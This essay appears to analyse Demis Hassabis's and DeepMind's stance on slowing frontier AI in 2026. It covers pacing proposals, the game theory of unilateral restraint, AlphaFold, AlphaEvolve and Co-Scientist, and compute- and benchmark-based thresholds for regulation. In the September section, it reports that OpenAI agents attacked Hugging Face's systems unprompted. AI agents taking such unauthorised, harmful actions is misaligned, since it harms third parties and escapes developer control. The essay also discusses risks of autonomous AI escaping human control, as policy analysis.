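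### From a possible slowdown to backing one

Later in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that the statement asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

In September Amodei went further and argued that developers should slow down now. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Under his plan, training would continue more slowly. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress,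 and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included China.

Hassabis replied on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). By backing a plan to start a slowdown, he went further than in his July essay, where he had kept one in reserve.

It is less clear how much Hassabis was giving up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei was calling for restraint while his own company was winning. Google was in almost the opposite position, because its next flagship model was months late and a slowdown by everyone would have given it time to catch up. Hassabis had wanted slower development long before Google fell behind, which is a good reason to think he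 meant it. Still, he gave up less by agreeing in September than the head of a leading company would have.

The easiest part of Amodei's plan was the use of outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to them on its own, and Altman said within days that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The report lists competition, the profit motive and pushback from Trump as obstacles to the rest of the plan.

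On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google was one of the six, and Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

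That is much weaker than the Standards Body, which Hassabis had hoped would be operating before the end of 2026. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He still described compulsory testing and a speed limit on self-improving AI as an early outline for legislation.

### What DeepMind has done

Military use is the clearest case of DeepMind's leaders loosening a limit under competition. DeepMind's founders reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis and Manyika wrote the accompanying blog post, in which they cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. Hassabis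 may have sincerely changed his mind about defence since 2014, but a rule that companies drop when rivals get stronger will not do much to restrain a race.

DeepMind's record on releases is mixed. Its best example of voluntary restraint is still its handling of its language models before ChatGPT, when it delayed releasing them but kept building them. The pace changed after the 2023 merger. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took weeks to publish the model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and safety tests. Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international safety commitment. In his 2026 essay, Hassabis lists publishing model cards among the practices frontier developers should adopt.

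Gemini 3 followed in November 2025, and many in the industry saw it as closing the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronext. A week after Hassabis published his essay, Google launched three more models. One of them, built to find and patch software vulnerabilities, went only to governments and trusted partners at first, which was a sensible precaution. The flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June target for a commercial reason. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the model was not yet good enough on some coding benchmarks.

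There is no public record of DeepMind stopping frontier training for safety reasons. OpenAI paused some of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That pause shows that a leading company can stop some of this work without waiting for everyone else, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI is more cautious in general, because the company was responding to an accident of its own.

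Hassabis also has less direct control over Gemini than he used to. In August 2026 he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis told staff that he would spend more time at Isomorphic. DeepMind's conduct up to that summer is fair evidence about his leadership, but Pichai and Kavukcuoglu are more responsible than he is for its later releases.

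### Whether one company's restraint changes anything

Hassabis's defence is that it would be no use for DeepMind to stop alone. He made this point about the signers of the 2023 letter, and at Davos he extended it to a single country and even to the whole of the West. The reasoning is simple enough to write down. If developer $i$ would reach AGI at time $T_i$, the world gets AGI at

$$T = \min(T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n).$$

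Slowing DeepMind down changes $T$ only if DeepMind is leading the race. Even then, the delay lasts only until the next company reaches AGI, perhaps a few months later, and that company may be less careful.

This treats the other developers' dates as fixed, when they depend partly on what DeepMind does. A company that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. It may also copy the rival's precautions, and Amodei argues in his November essay that this happens regularly. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, since it justifies having founded Anthropic. But OpenAI's quick promise to match the outside evaluators is an example of such copying.

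However, giving evaluators access badges does not have to slow a company down much, and nobody has shown that a halt in training would spread in the same way. Amodei himself considers stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Hassabis is probably right about a full stop by DeepMind alone.

At Davos, Hassabis said he thought he would support stopping if he knew that all the other companies had stopped. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which everyone would be willing to stop but nobody can be sure about the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a different comparison, since in a true prisoner's dilemma each company would keep going even if it knew that all the others had stopped. His answer makes the smaller steps more important, because the companies need good evidence of what their rivals are doing and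 each can supply some of it alone. Without waiting for China to agree, DeepMind could let outside evaluators watch its training runs and publish the exact conditions under which it would join a pause.

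## Whether scientific AI can be separated from frontier scaling

If companies or governments slowed down frontier AI, they would presumably want to keep AlphaFold and tools like it. They could do so only if the tools worked without a frontier model, someone would pay for and staff them without the race to AGI, and a rule could restrict frontier models but not the tools.

### Tools with their own designs

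AlphaFold 2 contains no general-purpose model and learned only from protein data, so it needs nothing from Gemini. AlphaFold 3 doesn't need Gemini either. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a single network for combinations of proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. AlphaFold 3 keeps AlphaFold 2's table of pairs but relies much less on aligned sequences. A diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, now places the atoms. In training, the network learns to recover the known positions of atoms after random noise has been added to them. To predict a structure, it starts from noise and removes it step by step.

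The team tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 structures of a small molecule attached to a protein, and counted a prediction as correct if it put the molecule within 2 ångströms of its real position. It did far better than standard docking programs, even though those programs were given information from the solved structure that AlphaFold 3 lacked. But the new design also made the model prone to hallucination, as chatbots are, and it sometimes produced false, orderly structure in parts of a protein that have none. The team reduced this by adding predictions from an older version of AlphaFold, which represented such parts as long, loose loops, to the training data.

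AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements that biologists could make of it, such as how active each gene is in a given type of cell. To judge a mutation, a researcher compares the model's predictions for the normal and altered sequences. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) found that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside models in 25 of 26 tests of this kind. According to Google DeepMind (2025), training one AlphaGenome model took four hours and half the computing power used to train its predecessor.

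Hassabis told Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize*, that AlphaFold needed "its own bespoke architecture". He expected many deep scientific problems to need one too until general models became fully general, which he thought was still some way off. Some tools might stay separate for longer because, he said, adding a lot of specialised data to a general model can weaken its other abilities, so at some point it's better to have the general model call a separate tool.

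Biology offers some support for this. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a November 2025 study in which general-purpose DNA models predicted gene activity less well than specialised ones, though extra training on the task might close the gap. But those models are general only about DNA, so we can't infer from the study how a model like Gemini would do.

### Tools that run on Gemini

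AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for new algorithms and mathematical objects. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, and Gemini writes altered versions of them. The evaluator scores these, the better ones join the pool, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve uses a small, fast Gemini model to produce many ideas and a larger one to produce better ones.

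Language models produce a lot of nonsense, but AlphaEvolve scores their answers and discards the bad ones, so it works only where a computer can score answers reliably. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's scientific work, says in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that a good evaluator is the only thing a problem needs for AlphaEvolve to work on it.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They usually had it evolve programs that search for an object rather than build it directly. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and was scored by the best object it found. One slow, compute-intensive call to Gemini could therefore lead to millions of trials that each needed little compute.

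AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for two 4×4 matrices takes $4^3 = 64$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be divided into four 2×2 blocks, so applying his method first to the blocks and then within them takes $7^2 = 49$. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, call it the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve, which is built on a general model, beat AlphaTensor, an earlier system that DeepMind built specifically for matrix multiplication. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor had improved only the case of binary arithmetic, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

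AlphaEvolve does not always need the best model available. Georgiev's team compared a strong model with one that cost about a thirtieth as much per word of output. On a fairly simple problem, the most economical approach was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder one, the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that runs on models anyone can download and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. But today's cheap models are about as good as the frontier models of a few years ago and rely heavily on the research behind them, so if developers had stopped scaling in 2020, no model would have been good enough for AlphaEvolve to use.

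Co-Scientist depends on Gemini even more. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) gave several copies of Gemini different jobs. Some propose hypotheses, and others criticise them, rank them in a tournament of debates and revise the winners. The system suggested new uses for existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of these drugs killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory at realistic doses. It also proposed how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and its explanation matched a finding that another research group had not yet published.

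Co-Scientist has no automatic evaluator like AlphaEvolve's. Its hypotheses scored higher the longer it ran, but Gemini did the scoring, so this is fairly weak evidence. The laboratory results are better evidence, but they are few, experts helped choose what to test, and killing cells in a dish doesn't show that a treatment will work in patients. The system can use different language models, and its developers expect it to improve as those models do.

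In mathematics, general models have advanced faster than Hassabis's 2025 remark might suggest. The Jacobian conjecture is an old claim about when a map built from polynomials must have an inverse of the same kind. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's general model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. That month, the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the study of 67 problems, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

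Few answers in biology can be checked as quickly as those in mathematics, and a general model can't deduce measurements that nobody has made. So scientific AI is easy to separate from frontier scaling for protein structures, but hard to separate for mathematics. General models are becoming common in biology too, but mostly alongside specialised tools. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using language models, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools like AlphaFold. Co-Scientist can use specialised models, and NTI describes coding agents that run biological software for researchers. Biologists could still use AlphaFold without general models, though they would lose a capable assistant.

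### Money, chips and people

DeepMind finished AlphaFold 2 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Google funded it when most of the company's revenue came from advertising and it had no chatbot business to protect from competitors. This is good evidence that a rich company will sometimes pay for a scientific tool like AlphaFold without a commercial race to AGI.

The tools don't need frontier amounts of computing either. In May 2026 Hassabis told Fortune that Isomorphic does not need "the same amount of compute an AGI lab needs", though he said more computing was the obvious way to speed up its work. He had earlier told Albergotti that DeepMind's scientists were still experimenting with designs and that their work was "not so much about the scaling". According to Epoch AI, the computing used for the largest specialised protein models has roughly doubled each year since 2022, a slower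 rate than before.

Isomorphic has also raised money outside Alphabet. Sifted reported that its investors in May included Britain's Sovereign AI fund, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's Temasek. They were funding drug discovery, not AGI, but it's hard to know whether they would have invested as much without the wider excitement about AI, which owes a lot to chatbots.

The tools are more closely tied to general AI through the ideas they share. In the Stanford talk published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis called AlphaFold "a specialized hybrid system" that uses many of the ideas in general-purpose systems. AlphaGenome uses transformers, and AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion. But neither idea required a model of frontier size, and a slower, shared AGI project would have kept producing new ideas. Scientific tools can therefore benefit from research on general AI without a race to scale it up.

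DeepMind's pursuit of AGI attracted researchers who then worked on AlphaFold, and a laboratory that built only scientific tools might have hired fewer of them. But the race to AGI also draws researchers and chips into Gemini. Without figures on how DeepMind divides them between Gemini and scientific work, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Hassabis complained at Stanford that "there should be 20 AlphaFolds" by now. A shortage of suitable problems may explain much of the shortfall. He told Manyika that DeepMind looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all three, but he admitted to Albergotti that few problems are like it. New data also arrive slowly. The public collection of protein structures grew by only 6.5% between 2022 and 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models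 in the Context of the AI Directives*. More experiments would probably help produce more AlphaFolds, and funders could pay for them whether or not the race to AGI continues.

### Drawing a line by computation

The simplest rule would restrict any model trained with more than a certain number of operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models above $10^{26}$ operations.

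AlphaFold 2 is nowhere near that. Its eleven days of training come to about $9.5 \times 10^5$ seconds, and its 128 cores to 64 chips. Each chip can do at most about $1.23 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum, a reasonable assumption for this kind of work, the total is

$$64 \times (1.23 \times 10^{14}) \times (9.5 \times 10^{5}) \times 0.4 \approx 3 \times 10^{21}.$$

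The $10^{26}$ threshold is about 33,000 times the compute used to train AlphaFold 2. The same method works for AlphaGenome, using the 256 chips Google DeepMind lists for its main training stage. Epoch AI gives a compute figure for a very large biological model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which Chinese researchers trained on protein sequences in 2023.

| Model | Training operations | Training runs that would fit into $10^{26}$ |
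|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome (one model) | About $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 500,000 |
| AlphaFold 2 | About $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 33,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About $6 \times 10^{23}$ | 170 |

A limit of $10^{26}$ would therefore easily spare biological tools, but it would also spare many frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass $10^{26}$, in February 2025. In December 2026, however, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than $10^{26}$. He said that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

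Regulators could lower the limit. At $10^{25}$ it would still be 17 times what xTrimoPGLM-100B used, and more than 3,000 times what AlphaFold 2 used. They would have to keep lowering it, though, because better methods get the same ability out of less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then an ability that costs $10^{26}$ operations today will cost no more than xTrimoPGLM-100B did after

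$$t = \frac{\log\left(10^{26} / (6 \times 10^{23})\right)}{\log g}$$

years. For $g = 3$, which is only an illustration, $t$ is a little under five years. After that, no limit on computation alone could stop a model with today's frontier abilities and spare the largest biological models, although AlphaFold 2 would have about another five years.

### Misuse of narrow tools

Biden's order set a stricter reporting rule for some scientific tools than for other AI models. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was $10^{23}$ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. xTrimoPGLM-100B was above its threshold, while the Claude models Kaplan described would have been below theirs.

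The limit was stricter because a tool that helps a chemist or biologist design something useful may also help someone design something harmful, even if the tool is neither general nor autonomous. Some developers now leave data on certain viruses out of their training sets to reduce this danger. Hassabis's two main fears about AI are that systems will act on their own and that people will use them for harm. Narrow tools largely avoid the first danger but not the second, so it would be a mistake to stop general AI and leave every narrow tool unregulated.

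Sorting models by their data also has problems. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with $10^{25}$ operations could train on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences without being "primarily" biological. It would have fallen below both of the order's reporting thresholds, yet might have been as capable in biology as a smaller model that had to report.

### Drawing a line by benchmarks

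The Standards Body that Hassabis proposed in his July 2026 essay would identify frontier models by their benchmark scores instead of counting operations. This addresses Kaplan's point, since a model that reaches the frontier with little compute would still qualify.

It also works well for AlphaFold, which can't write code or answer questions and would score nothing on tests of general ability. But if the body added a test of protein design because of the biological risks, some narrow tools might qualify as frontier models. That might be sensible for dangerous tools, but the category would no longer separate general AI from scientific tools.

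AlphaEvolve is a harder case. The Gemini models inside it would presumably be frontier models, and Google would submit them for testing before release. AlphaEvolve itself is software wrapped around those models, and the essay proposes no separate test for such software. Yet Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve "substantially enhances" what the underlying models can do. *CodeEvolve* got comparable results on several problems with downloadable models, so a model just below the threshold might do frontier-level work with a good evaluator and days to run. The body would need to test models together with the best software of this kind.

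If the training of new models slowed, mathematicians could still use AlphaEvolve with existing Gemini models, but it would improve more slowly. AlphaEvolve also helps build AI, however. Google DeepMind reports that it sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%, and that a scheduling method it found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. These gains are modest, but a user can switch AlphaEvolve from mathematics to AI development by changing only the evaluator. A rule that allowed its use in mathematics but limited its use in AI development would have to cover what people do with AlphaEvolve as well as which models they may train.

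### Stopping at tools or going on to AGI

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute, want to halt the race to AGI but keep what they call "tool AI". They argue that people can get most of what they hope for from AI, such as new medicines and materials, from systems that stay under human control. AGI, in their view, would add the danger of losing that control, which nobody yet knows how to prevent. AlphaFold is a natural example for them because it has been very useful to science and has no goals of its own.

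Tool AI does not have to be narrow, however. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is extremely good at one task and has no autonomy. Co-Scientist is general, but scientists set its goals and decide what to test. Aguirre's position could therefore allow some of the general models that mathematicians now use. But autonomy depends largely on the software around a model, so a company that has trained a very capable general model can fairly easily turn it into an autonomous agent. Somebody would therefore have to check how companies use their models after training.

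Hassabis shares the enthusiasm for tools but thinks AGI would be the "ultimate tool" for science. He said at Stanford that he had found too many big questions to tackle in one lifetime, so he decided to build something that could help with all of them. A dedicated team took about four years to get from the start of AlphaFold to AlphaFold 2, which solved one problem. AGI could move from one problem to the next, including those with little data or no clear measure of success, where the AlphaFold approach doesn't work. Choosing the right target for a drug may be one such problem. Hassabis also told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and that current systems lack the creativity for it.

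This is a good argument that AGI would be useful, but a weaker one that scientists need it soon. In the same conversation with Manyika, Hassabis expected human experts to keep supplying the conjectures and hypotheses for the next decade or so, while AI made them perhaps ten or a hundred times more efficient. The Jacobian result fits that description, since the model settled a question that mathematicians had asked long before. His forecast is hard to reconcile with his view that AGI could arrive by about 2030, because a system with all the abilities of the human mind would form its own hypotheses. But if he is right about the next decade, narrow tools and today's general models could do most of what scientists would want from AGI during a ten-year delay.
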